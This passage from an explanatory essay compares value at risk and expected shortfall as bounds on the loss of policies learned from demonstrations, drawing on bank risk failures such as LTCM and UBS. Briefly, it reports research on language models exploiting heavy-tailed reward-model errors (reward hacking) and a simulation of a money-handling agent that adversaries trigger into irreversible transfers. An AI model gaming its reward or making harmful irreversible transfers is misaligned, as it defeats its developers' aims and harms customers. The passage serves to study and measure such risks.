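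Their counterexample needs only one decision. The agent starts in one of two situations with equal probability. In the first, it can play safe and get 0, or gamble with a 40% chance of losing 50 and a 60% chance of gaining 100. In the second, it has no choice and gains 10. The risk measure is the average loss in the worst half of cases. This is 0 if the agent plays safe and 14 if it gambles, so the lowest achievable figure is 0. The method gives −4, an average gain of 4 in the worst half, which no policy can achieve.

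The error comes from the order of two steps, choosing actions and dividing the cases. To calculate expected shortfall, the method finds the most damaging way to divide the worst half of cases between the two situations. It does this correctly for a fixed policy. But when it searches for a policy, it chooses the best action for each possible division, as if the agent could see the worst case before acting. The VaR calculation uses the most favourable division instead, so both steps are maximisations. Their order doesn't change the result, so the method works for VaR. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (2024) builds a learning algorithm on a decomposition of this kind.

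Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that the method can overestimate how well even a given policy performs when that policy's actions depend on the current risk level. They also constructed a task in which no single policy of this kind is best for every initial risk level, and recommended training a separate policy for each level that matters.

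This gives VaR a limited advantage. Hau and colleagues note that methods that track the reward collected so far, instead of the risk level, remain correct for expected shortfall, although researchers have considered them slow. BROIL isn't affected either, because it averages over chance events and applies expected shortfall only to the uncertainty about the reward.

### What evidence would settle the matter

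The most direct test would be to add up bounds on tasks whose true reward functions are known and count how often the total loss exceeds the sum. A first attempt could use Brown and Niekum's 200 grid worlds. Each has a bound and a true loss, so one could put the worlds into groups of two, ten or fifty and check whether the share of groups whose total loss exceeds the sum is above 5%. If that share rose with group size, adding bounds would be unsafe even for independent tasks. Those bounds were cautious, though, so the test should also include cases with more demonstrations, where many bounds are close to zero.

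Independent worlds can't show what happens when errors are related. To test that, researchers would need several tasks learned from one demonstrator, with some policies likely to fail under the same reward functions and others under opposite ones. They could also leave the same feature out of every robot's reward function and measure how often the robots fail together.

A jump in VaR just above the chosen level is a warning sign that designers can spot without knowing the true reward function. Actuarial Review recommends reporting VaR at several levels instead of one, which would show such a jump. In the hospital example, each robot's VaR is 0 at 95% and 100 at 97%. When VaR jumps like this, designers should not add the bounds without using stricter levels or a joint calculation.

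## How much loss lies beyond the bound?

How far losses can exceed a VaR bound depends on the shape of the tail, or how quickly the probability of a loss falls with its size.

### From the shape of the tail to the gap

A normal tail falls off very quickly. If losses are normal with a mean of zero, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 99% expected shortfall is 2.67, about 1.15 times as much. A Pareto tail, the simplest power law, falls off more slowly. Once a loss is beyond the VaR, v, the chance that it exceeds some larger amount x is (v/x)^a, where a is the tail index. Integrating this over all x above v gives an average excess of v/(a − 1), so:

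expected shortfall = VaR × a / (a − 1)

| Tail | 99% expected shortfall ÷ 99% VaR | 99.9% VaR ÷ 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 11 | 8.1 |
| Pareto, a = 1 | no finite average | 10 |

For a normal tail, the ratio of expected shortfall to value at risk falls as the confidence level rises, reaching 1.09 at 99.9%. For a Pareto tail, the ratio is the same at every level.

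When losses have a heavy tail, past experience can make the average loss beyond the VaR look too small. With a tail index of 1.1, half of the losses beyond the VaR are less than 1.9 times the VaR, and 93% are below the average, which is 11 times the VaR. Someone who has seen a dozen such losses has a 41% chance of never having seen one as large as the average.

### What banks and hedge funds found

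Stulz recounts that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) told its investors to expect a loss of more than 20% in only one year out of 50. Feridun (2005) writes in *Value at Risk* that the fund aimed for a daily volatility of $45 million. Over a month of 21 trading days, that implies a standard deviation of about $206 million and, if returns are normal, a 99% VaR of about $480 million.

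The official account of Long-Term Capital Management is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The fund began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital and had $4.1 billion left at the end of July. In August, when Russia defaulted, it lost $1.8 billion, nearly four times its monthly VaR. If losses followed a normal distribution, the average loss in months that exceeded the VaR would be about $550 million. In September, fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund.

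A heavier tail doesn't fully explain the loss. If the VaR of $480 million had been right and the tail had an index of 3, a loss of $1.8 billion would still occur only about once in 5,300 months, or 440 years. But Feridun notes that volatility could easily double in turbulent markets. With the same tail and double the VaR, a loss that large would occur once in 55 years. We can't tell from one overshoot how much of it came from the tail and how much from a VaR that was too low.

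The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found evidence of the latter. LTCM had spread its money across many countries but bet nearly everywhere that the gaps between safe and risky yields would narrow. The gaps widened everywhere at once, and the fund's positions were so large that it couldn't sell them quickly without losing more. Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, also attributes the fund's underestimate of its risk to its reliance on short-term history and its concentration of risk.

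Larger losses followed in the financial crisis. For *The prudential regime for trading activities* (2010), Britain's Financial Services Authority collected data from ten international banks on investment-banking losses of at least $100 million each between January 2007 and March 2009. These losses totaled $240 billion, about 160% of the average capital the banks held against market and credit risk.

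VaR models determined at most part of that capital, so this comparison is an imperfect test of VaR. About 30% of the losses were on positions that the banks valued at market prices but kept outside the trading book, and these positions carried no market-risk charge. The study also left out profits, and every bank's capital covered its net result. On the other hand, the study included only banks that survived.

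The figures for single products are clearer. Super-senior tranches, the safest slices of repackaged debt, started with the top credit rating, and the required capital was about 1.6%. At the end of 2007, six large institutions valued theirs at roughly 20% to 80% of face value, so they had lost between 12 and 50 times the required capital. Banks had also insured such tranches with specialist insurers, whose finances depended on the same assets. When the tranches fell in value, the insurance did too, and the ten banks wrote off $37 billion on it.

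The Financial Services Authority concluded that VaR can be a good measure in normal times but doesn't adequately capture rare, severe stress. The Basel Committee later tried to address this weakness by adopting expected shortfall, which averages the losses in the tail. But a bank that had calculated expected shortfall from calm pre-crisis data would also have missed most of the loss on those tranches, because the data contained nothing like it.

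### How normalising the reward caps policy loss

The reward function limits how large a policy loss can be. In Brown and Niekum's grid worlds, each cell has one active feature, and the weights are normalised so that their absolute values sum to 1. The rewards of any two cells therefore differ by at most 1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the loss can't exceed 10, the limit mentioned earlier.

A VaR bound is more informative when losses are capped, because the cap limits how much the losses beyond the bound can add to the expected loss. With one demonstration, the 0.95-VaR bound averaged 0.94. Even if every loss in the remaining 5% of cases were at the cap of 10, the expected loss would be at most 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 10, or about 1.4.

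The losses in that test also seem to have had thin tails. The 0.99-VaR bound was 22% above the 0.95-VaR bound with one demonstration and 16% above it with nine. The gap would be 41% for a normal distribution with mean zero and 71% for a Pareto tail with index 3.

But the cap on loss depends on the choice of unit. In the motorway test, the policy that tried to hit other cars had a bound of 2.44, about a quarter of the most that any policy could lose. That figure would be the same however much harm a real collision would do. Discounting further weakens the link between loss and real harm. If a car crashes once, at the twentieth step, and then drives on, the crash adds at most 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, to the loss, which can be less than staying in a slightly worse lane for ever would add.

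In the nurse example, whether the average loss is finite depends on the unit. When the robot lifts a heavy patient quickly, its normalised loss is 9w − 6 for any w above two thirds, where w is the penalty per jolt and 1 − w the penalty per minute. Dividing this loss by w expresses it in jolts, and dividing it by 1 − w expresses it in minutes, meaning the extra time the nurse would accept to avoid the loss.

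| Unit of loss | 95% VaR | 99% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reward | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.89 |
| Minutes | 111 | 591 | no finite average |
| Jolts | 2.85 | 2.97 | 2.92 |

All three rows use the same posterior, with w uniform between 0.5 and 1. Measured in minutes, the probability of a loss above x is 6/(x + 9), a power-law tail with an index of 1. The average loss is infinite because a nurse with w close to 1 would accept almost any number of extra minutes to avoid a jolt. Measured in jolts, the loss can't exceed 3, because the quick lift causes only three more jolts than the careful one.

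The loss measured in jolts is the easiest to interpret, but a doctor would still have to judge whether a jolt means a moment's discomfort or a broken hip. A hospital needs that judgement to decide whether a bound of 2.85 is acceptable.

### Heavy tails in reward models

Language models offer some evidence on how large errors in a learned reward can be. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' behaviour. They hope the reward model stays accurate near the original behaviour.

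*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this penalty can fail if the reward model's error has a heavy tail. Suppose the original model gives an answer whose error exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new model could behave the same way, except that one in 100,000 of its answers is overrated by a million points. Its average score would rise by 10, but its KL divergence from the original model would be only about 0.00016, by the paper's approximation. If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), the original model would give such overrated answers far more rarely, and the same change would produce a divergence of about 10.

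If the reward error has a heavy tail, the new model's score can therefore rise without limit while its answers are no more useful than the original's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The developers lose the improvement they were training for, but the theorem doesn't imply that the answers become much worse. A heavy tail in the reward error therefore need not mean a heavy tail in the harm. A bounded reward function also prevents the problem, so normalisation helps in training even though it hides how severe losses are.

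Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. One model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were close to normally distributed. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, had close to normally distributed scores for 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, but its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These tests measured scores rather than errors, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

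*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for, so the researchers had to create heavy tails artificially to study them. In *Best-of-Tails* (2026), rewards have a maximum of 1, and a heavy tail means that many answers score close to it. The shape of the tail depends on the prompt, so a single tail index for a whole reward model could hide prompts where the problem is much worse.

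### A simulation of agents that handle money

Losses from actions in the world don't have a normalised cap. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) simulates 500,000 episodes of a customer-service agent that can move money, with 12 consequential steps in each. In 3% of episodes, an adversary triggers bad behaviour, and harmful actions simultaneously become more frequent, more damaging and harder to reverse. Irreversible transfers, with a median size of $80,000, also become 20 times as likely.

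| Loss per episode, with no safeguards | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1,775 |
| 99% VaR | $16,764 |
| 99% expected shortfall | about $166,000 |
| 99.9% VaR | $373,084 |

The 99.9% VaR is about 22 times the 99% VaR. The worst 1% of episodes account for about 94% of the expected loss, and the adversary triggered 98% of those episodes. Multiplying the average probability, severity and reach of harmful actions as though they were independent gives an expected loss of only $838.

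When Nagaraj and Lee added human review and made more actions reversible, the 99% VaR fell below the $2,500 limit they had set. The expected shortfall stayed above the limit because review sometimes missed an irreversible transfer. A firm would therefore have approved the agent if it applied the limit to VaR, but rejected it if it applied the same limit to expected shortfall.

All the parameters are illustrative, so the simulation can't establish how heavy the tail is for real agents, but it does show how a heavy tail could arise without a power law. A Pareto tail with the same 22-fold jump from the 99% VaR to the 99.9% VaR would have an index of about 0.74 and therefore no finite average, whereas the simulated average is modest. The jump comes from mixing ordinary episodes with a few attacks, so a tail index fitted to either group alone would miss it.

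### How reliable is an average of the tail?

Supporters of the quantile can reply that an estimated tail average is unreliable. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of losing 10, and its other losses in the worst 5% of cases are all 1. The true 95% expected shortfall is 1.18. With 495 independent samples, there is a 61% chance that none contains the loss of 10, in which case the estimate is 1.00. If exactly one does, the estimate is 1.36.

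Guarantees require far more data. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, give an upper confidence bound on expected shortfall that works for any distribution with a known maximum loss. The bound in effect shifts some probability to that maximum, to allow for bad cases the sample missed, and then averages the tail. At 95% confidence, it shifts a share of √(1.5/n) for n independent samples. With 495 samples that is 5.5%, more than the whole 5% tail, so the bound equals the maximum loss whatever the samples contain.

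| Independent samples, none with a loss above 1 | Upper bound on 95% expected shortfall, if the maximum loss is 10 |
|---|---|
| 495 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.7 |

By comparison, 59 independent samples are enough for an upper bound on the 95% VaR, even if losses have no maximum. This guarantee for expected shortfall requires a maximum loss.

The objection is much stronger for banks than for robots. A bank can't generate another century of market prices, and its observations also come in clusters. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) recommends that banks test their estimates on simulated data with both heavy tails and volatility that persists over time. A robot's designers can draw 100,000 reward functions if they have enough computing power. Their samples will resemble one another too. A longer run fixes that, but it can't reveal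 a danger to which the posterior gives too little weight.

Extreme-value methods fit a curve to the largest losses in a sample and extend it past the largest one. A developer could use them to forecast how badly a system will behave in a million uses after testing it in a few hundred. Suppose the tail index estimated from the 25 largest losses is 3. If the tail is Pareto and the losses are independent, a 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 2.2 to 4.9, so the 99.9% VaR could be from 2.2 to 6.1 times the 95% VaR. The forecast also assumes that rare failures lie on the same curve as milder ones, but the simulated attacks do not.

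Without loss data to fit, someone has to assume the shape of the tail. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests borrowing the loss distribution of a similar process without AI, such as an older warehouse robot, and adding a small probability of an extreme failure with a heavy tail. Experts would choose that probability and the heaviness of the tail until data became available. If one expert chooses a tail index of 3 and another chooses 1.1, expected shortfall far into the tail is 1.5 times VaR for the first and 11 times VaR for the second. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, is stricter and permits VaR or expected shortfall only when the loss distribution is defensible. Otherwise, it calls for stress scenarios and bounds.

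### Data that would show the shape

Designers can compute VaR at 95%, 99% and 99.9% from a large sample of the posterior and compare the ratios between them with those in the first table. They should do this in a physical unit, such as jolts, as well as in normalised reward.

People need to check the answers that a reward model scores highest, since large errors would be among them. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes a test of the tail for systems that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The paper presents the test as an audit before deployment and requires independent checks against the truth, partly because developers could otherwise use the test to optimise against a weak reward model.

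The best data on harm in the world would be records of losses from deployed systems, including the number of uses in which nothing went wrong. *R-BED* recommends stating the unit and denominator of every loss rate and subtracting the loss that would have occurred without the AI system. Distinguishing a tail index of 3 from an index of 2, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 70 independent losses beyond the threshold. If the threshold is the 99% VaR, that means recording about 7,000 uses.

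Developers can reach that number sooner by staging the dangerous cases. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, 10,000 ordinary episodes would include only about 300 attacks. A developer could instead run 10,000 attacks, measure the losses and give them a weight of 3% in the overall distribution. That would show how severe the losses are, but the developer would still have to estimate the 3% from experience, and attackers can change how often they attack.

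## Is the true reward inside the model?

A posterior contains only the reward functions that its designers allowed for. If the demonstrator's true reward function isn't among them, or if the designers have misjudged how the demonstrator chooses, the bound can be far too low even when the tail is thin and the sampler has run long enough. This is model risk, the risk that the model producing the loss distribution is wrong. For a learned policy, it can come from the list of features, the prior, the sampler or the model of the demonstrator.

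### Features, prior and sampler

A missing feature does the most damage. In Brown and Niekum's motorway test, the simulator recorded whether the car was tailgating, but the reward depended only on its lane and on collisions. Two policies that use the lanes equally and hit the same number of cars therefore have the same loss under every reward function in the posterior. Their bounds would be identical even if one policy tailgated constantly and the other never did. Demonstrations from a driver who hates tailgating wouldn't help, because the sampler would have to fit that driver's lane changes using the other features, perhaps by giving the left lane a higher reward.

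As Brown and Niekum note, a weighted sum of features isn't restrictive in itself, because each feature can be as complicated as the designer likes. But the designer still has to think of the right features.

The prior matters wherever the demonstrations carry no information, as with the two priors for the nurse's penalty per jolt. Brown and Niekum left the effects of other priors to future work.

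Running a random walk for longer usually corrects its errors. Fast approximations can have errors that extra computing time doesn't remove, such as the overconfidence of the AVRIL posterior in the comparison by Bajgar and colleagues.

The model of the demonstrator is harder to check than any of these because it describes a person's mistakes. Brown and Niekum's method describes those mistakes with one number, the confidence parameter c.

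### Ten choices and one parameter

Suppose a demonstrator faces the same choice between actions a and b ten times and picks a eight times. The designers start with two equally plausible reward functions. Action a is better by 0.1 under hypothesis A, and action b is better by 0.1 under hypothesis B. The robot will choose a, so its policy loss is 0 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true.

In the softmax model, each choice of a multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^(0.1c), and each choice of b divides them by the same factor. Eight choices of a and two of b therefore give:

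odds of A against B = e^(0.1c × (8 − 2)) = e^(0.6c)

| c | How often the demonstrator picks the better action | Probability of hypothesis B | 95% bound | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 23.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 60% | 8.3% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 62% | 4.7% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 69% | 0.8% | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 80% | 0.02% | 0 | 0 |

The 95% bound falls from 0.1 to 0 between c = 4 and c = 5, although the demonstrations and the robot's policy are the same. A stricter level only moves the drop, which occurs at about c = 7.7 for the 99% bound.

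The choices give some information about c. At c = 100, a demonstrator would pick the worse action two or more times in only about one in 11 million sets of ten choices, so the designers can rule that value out. But if A is true, eight or more choices of a will occur 17% of the time at c = 4 and 21% at c = 5. Ten choices can't distinguish those two values, and the bound depends on which one is right. The best-fitting value is about 14, so a designer who fitted c to the data would put the probability of hypothesis B at 0.02% after only ten observations.

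The designers also cannot tell from one kind of choice whether a demonstrator is careless or nearly indifferent, because the softmax formula contains c only as a multiplier of the difference in value between actions. A demonstrator with c = 10 who thinks action a is better by 0.1 behaves exactly like one with c = 100 who thinks it is better by 0.01. The designers need several different kinds of choice, with the reward on a fixed scale, to tell the two apart.

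The odds also assume that the ten choices are independent. If the demonstrator made only five decisions and carried out each twice, eight choices out of ten are really four out of five, and at c = 5 the odds in favour of A drop from 20:1 to 4.5:1. Hypothesis B then has a probability of 18%, and the 95% bound is 0.1 again. Successive steps of a demonstration are often related in this way. For example, a nurse who has decided on a careful lift makes dozens of small movements that follow from that one decision.

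### A demonstrator who slips at random

Brown and Niekum tested the effect of c on 200 random grid worlds. At each step, their simulated demonstrator took the best action with 80% probability and a random one otherwise. With c above 1 and up to 10, the 0.95-VaR bound was highly accurate and still tighter than the worst-case bound. With c = 50, the 0.95-VaR bound often fell below the true loss.

A value of 50 was in line with earlier work, which had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators. Brown and Niekum used 100 for perfect demonstrators.

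Where one of the four actions is best, this demonstrator takes it 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, a ratio of 17 to 1, however large the mistake. In a softmax model, larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. A ratio of 17 corresponds to c = 5.7 if the mistake lowers the return by 0.5, and to c = 57 if it lowers it by 0.05, so no single value of c describes this demonstrator. At c = 50, a mistake that lowers the return by 0.5 should be 72 billion times rarer than the best action. After a few such mistakes, the sampler will favour reward functions under which they weren't mistakes. Brown and Niekum call this overfitting to the noise.

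A low c protected the bound because it left the posterior broad. That is a sensible default, but it makes the bound looser and keeps the posterior close to the prior, so the bound is only as safe as the prior. The test was also easy, because the robot knew every feature and the mistakes had no pattern. Brown and Niekum left tuning c for a particular person to future work. They mention a method that learns c from many demonstrations of differing quality, which a designer with only a handful of demonstrations will not have.

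### When more demonstrations make the bound worse

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose hypothesis B is true, so action b is better by 0.1, but the demonstrator picks a 60% of the time out of habit because it is easier to reach. If the designers set c = 4, the model predicts that a demonstrator would also pick a 60% of the time under hypothesis A, so it fits the data perfectly even though A is false.

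After ten choices, six of them for a, hypothesis B still has a probability of 31%, and the 95% bound is 0.1, which is the robot's true loss. After a hundred choices, sixty of them for a, the odds against B are about 3,000 to 1. The extra demonstrations have lowered the bound to 0, which is incorrect because the true loss is still 0.1.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved a general result of this kind in *The Bernstein–Von-Mises Theorem under Misspecification*. Under certain regularity conditions, when the candidates don't include the truth, the posterior concentrates on the one closest to it in KL divergence. The posterior's width generally doesn't reflect how much the estimate would vary between data sets, so a 95% interval may not contain even that closest candidate 95% of the time, let alone the truth.

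Researchers disagree about how much this matters for inferring rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that a very mild error in the model of the demonstrator can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors. But they had to choose those biases adversarially, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Villin and colleagues' guarantee loosens in the same way when the expert departs from the softmax rule.

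The proportional results are encouraging for a designer who has studied the demonstrator and knows roughly how far off the model is. They are less useful for certifying a policy learned from a new person, because the designer can't quantify the model's error. In the habit example, the model's predictions matched the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, but its conclusion was still wrong.

### Bayesian REX

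Writing features by hand is impractical when a robot or program learns from images, so Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) used a neural network to learn them in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from rankings of demonstrations, and they tested it on Atari games with the scores hidden.

They first trained a network to compress each screen into 64 numbers. Its training tasks included predicting which of two demonstrations ranked higher, what the next screen would be and which action the player had taken. They then froze the network and treated the reward as a weighted sum of the 64 numbers. To sample the weights, they replaced the softmax over actions with a similar formula for rankings:

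P(demonstration j ranks above i) = exp(βR(j)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

R is the total predicted reward of a demonstration, and β represents confidence in the rankings, much as c does for the demonstrator's actions. Because the formula needs no planning, a laptop could draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes. The standard method would have needed more than ten hours for a single sample on these games. But the samples differ only in how they weight the 64 numbers, so the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about whether the network found the right features.

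Brown and colleagues calculated each policy's average predicted return and a 95% lower bound on it. Higher values are better for both, whereas a bound on policy loss is better when it is lower. Predicted returns aren't in game points, so only their ranking of the policies can be compared with the ranking by score. Policies A to D are the same program at successive stages of training on the true score.

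| Beam Rider policy | Average predicted return | 95% lower bound | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

Brown and colleagues had noticed that better policies played longer games, and suspected that the learned reward gave a little credit for every step. To test this, they tried a policy that never acts. It survived until the emulator timed out after 99,994 steps, 73 times as long as policy A's average game. Its predicted reward per step was about a twelfth of A's, but over so many steps it added up to the highest average predicted total of the five policies. The uncertainty added up as well, and the lower bound correctly ranked the policy last.

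In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to break rows of bricks. The do-nothing policy never releases the ball. The table also includes a policy trained on the most probable reward function.

| Breakout policy | Average predicted return | 95% lower bound | Bound after two more ranked examples | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| B | 6.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 15.8 |
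| C | 10.6 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
| Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | −13.5 | 0 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 289.1 | 401.0 |

In Breakout, the bound at first ranked the best policy last, below one that did nothing. The best of the 12 demonstrations had scored only 32, so none of them reached the top rows of bricks. As Brown and colleagues explain, the rankings could not rule out that a player should hit only the lower rows. The lower bound therefore partly measured how unfamiliar a policy was. The least familiar policy happened to be excellent in Breakout, whereas the unfamiliar one in Beam Rider was useless.

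The researchers then added one game from each of the two misjudged policies, ranking the 401-point policy above all the demonstrations and the do-nothing policy below them. With these additions, the bound put all six policies in the right order. So a small amount of well-chosen evidence can correct a posterior. But the two policies whose positions changed were the ones that had supplied the new examples, so the result gives little assurance about other strange policies that nobody has ranked yet.

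A test with human players is more reassuring because it included an attempt at deception. One person pretended to play Beam Rider, moving and firing while trying not to hit any enemies. The bound ranked this game below an honest but poor one and above one in which the player steered into enemy fire, which matches the order of the scores.

### UBS in 2007

By the summer of 2007, UBS held $50 billion of super-senior tranches of repackaged mortgage debt, which the market considered virtually free of risk. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS wrote their value down by about $21.7 billion, or 43%, and they were its largest source of loss.

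The Commission found that the bank's stress scenarios had been far too optimistic, and its treatment of hedges made matters worse. A press article reposted on the investment forum iTulip, *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*, describes how UBS insured only 2–4% of many of these positions and then counted them as fully hedged, so they netted to zero and did not appear in its VaR figures. This omission is equivalent to the missing tailgating feature. Even if UBS had raised the confidence level to 99.9% or switched to expected shortfall, those positions would still have added nothing to the result.

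The error seems to have been honest. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The bank kept adding to the holding in the second quarter of 2007. In May, managers of the business prepared a paper that forecast further growth, which would require higher VaR limits.

UBS had the relevant information. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes how the bank's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages while its trading teams were asking for higher limits. Some competitors had begun to cut their exposure in the third quarter of 2006. But a risk model that treats a top-rated tranche as safe has no input for an analyst's doubts about house prices, so those doubts can't change the result.

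Checking one risk model against another may reveal a problem only once losses have begun. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Daníelsson, James and colleagues, 2016) found that standard risk models give similar readings in calm periods but diverge considerably in times of market distress. Agreement in calm periods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

Posteriors behave similarly. In the nurse example, the careful lift has no loss with ordinary patients under either prior, because the nurse has demonstrated that lift with them. The two priors give different bounds only with heavy patients. A designer who wants to learn from comparing models should compare them on situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Unlike a bank, the designer can simulate these situations in advance.

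### Using several models

The simplest remedy for an unknown c is to average over several values. Suppose the designers in the ten-choice example initially consider c = 2 and c = 10 equally likely. If they compromise on c = 6, hypothesis B has a probability of 2.7% and the 95% bound is 0. If they keep both values and update their weights using the choices, hypothesis B has a probability of 6.5% and the bound is 0.1. The probability is higher because averaging still allows for a careless demonstrator.

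Averaging over c doesn't correct for the habit, because every positive value of c favours hypothesis A as long as a is the more frequent choice. The designers would have to include the habit as a possibility. If they gave it a prior probability of 10%, hypothesis B would keep a probability of about 10% after a hundred choices, and the 95% bound would stay at the correct value of 0.1. But they would have to think of the habit first, and allowing for every habit they can think of would make the bound very loose.

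Several models also provide less protection than one would expect from their number if they share a source. In the 2020 Atari tests, many sets of weights could be sampled on top of one frozen network, but a feature missing from the network would be missing from all of them. *Trading with the Devil* (Zhang, 2025) makes a related point about finance, arguing that training a large model from scratch is so expensive that many traders will adapt the same pretrained one, and their strategies will share its signals. In the case of UBS, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission observed that virtually all other market participants had made the same errors as the bank, and that supervisors had missed the danger too.

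A more cautious approach is to use the worst case among the hypotheses that remain plausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) develops a version of this approach, using a cautious hypothesis that is plausible given the data to bound the probability of harm under the true one. A simple rule of this type would keep every hypothesis at least a hundredth as probable as the leading one. If the leading hypothesis has a probability of 40% and a dangerous one has 1%, the rule counts the dangerous hypothesis in full, whereas a 95% VaR can ignore it.

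This is an improvement when the posterior is roughly right and spread over many candidates, but the true reward must still be among those candidates and remain plausible. In the habit example, hypothesis B is only a three-thousandth as probable as A after a hundred choices, so the rule drops it. The worst-case bound from feature counts doesn't depend on c, but it can't account for a missing feature either.

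### Independent validation

Banks' other defence against model risk is to have someone else examine the model. From April 2011, the main American guidance on this was the supervisory letter SR 11-7. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) summarises its approach as independent validation of a model's conceptual soundness, continuing monitoring, and comparison of its outputs with outcomes.

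On 17 April 2026 the regulators replaced it with a new letter, SR 26-2, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The full text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The consultancy Management Solutions, in its *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, considers the new letter more flexible about where those experts sit in the organisation. The guidance is explicitly non-binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices that result.

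Much of this would also apply to a learned policy. A validator who compared the motorway simulator's records with the list of reward features would notice that the list omitted tailgating. Recomputing the bound at both c = 4 and c = 5 takes minutes, and would show whether the designer had picked the value that made the policy look better. The Federal Reserve recommends comparing alternative assumptions in this way, and asks banks to consider risks from assumptions that several models share. None of these checks requires observing the true policy loss.

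However, the guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, confirms in *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC issued a separate framework for bank examiners on those systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is a term the US government now uses for AI. The framework suggests that uses with graver consequences may warrant more independent validation, even when the technology is simple. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework doesn't create new supervisory expectations for banks.

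Aldridge and Krawciw raise the more basic difficulty that periodic validation assumes a model stays the same between reviews, while a system that retrains itself keeps changing. A robot that asks for demonstrations has this problem too, because its posterior and perhaps its policy change after every answer. The validator would have to approve the procedure, including the features and the range of c, and require the checks to be rerun after each update.

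There is little direct evidence on how well validation catches a wrong assumption. In 2007, UBS's risk controllers accepted the same ratings and hedges as the traders. A validator of a learned policy could easily accept the designers' list of features in the same way. It would help to have someone who knows the task but has never seen that list watch the policy in unfamiliar situations and rank what they see. In Breakout, two such rankings moved the best policy from last place to first.

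## Can a bound be checked against outcomes?

At the end of each trading day, a bank knows whether its loss exceeded the VaR it stated the day before. That gives about 250 comparisons a year, and regulators set part of the bank's capital requirement by how many days the loss exceeded the VaR. They need this check because banks use their own models and, according to *Strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, have the means and the incentive to under-report their risk.

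### Counting exceptions

If a 99% VaR is right and the days are independent, a bank should have 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 days. In 1995 the economist Paul Kupiec proposed a test that compares two probabilities of the observed count, one under the stated exception rate and one under the rate that fits the data best. For x exceptions in n days and a stated rate p:

LR = 2 × [ x·ln((x/n) / p) + (n − x)·ln((1 − x/n) / (1 − p)) ]

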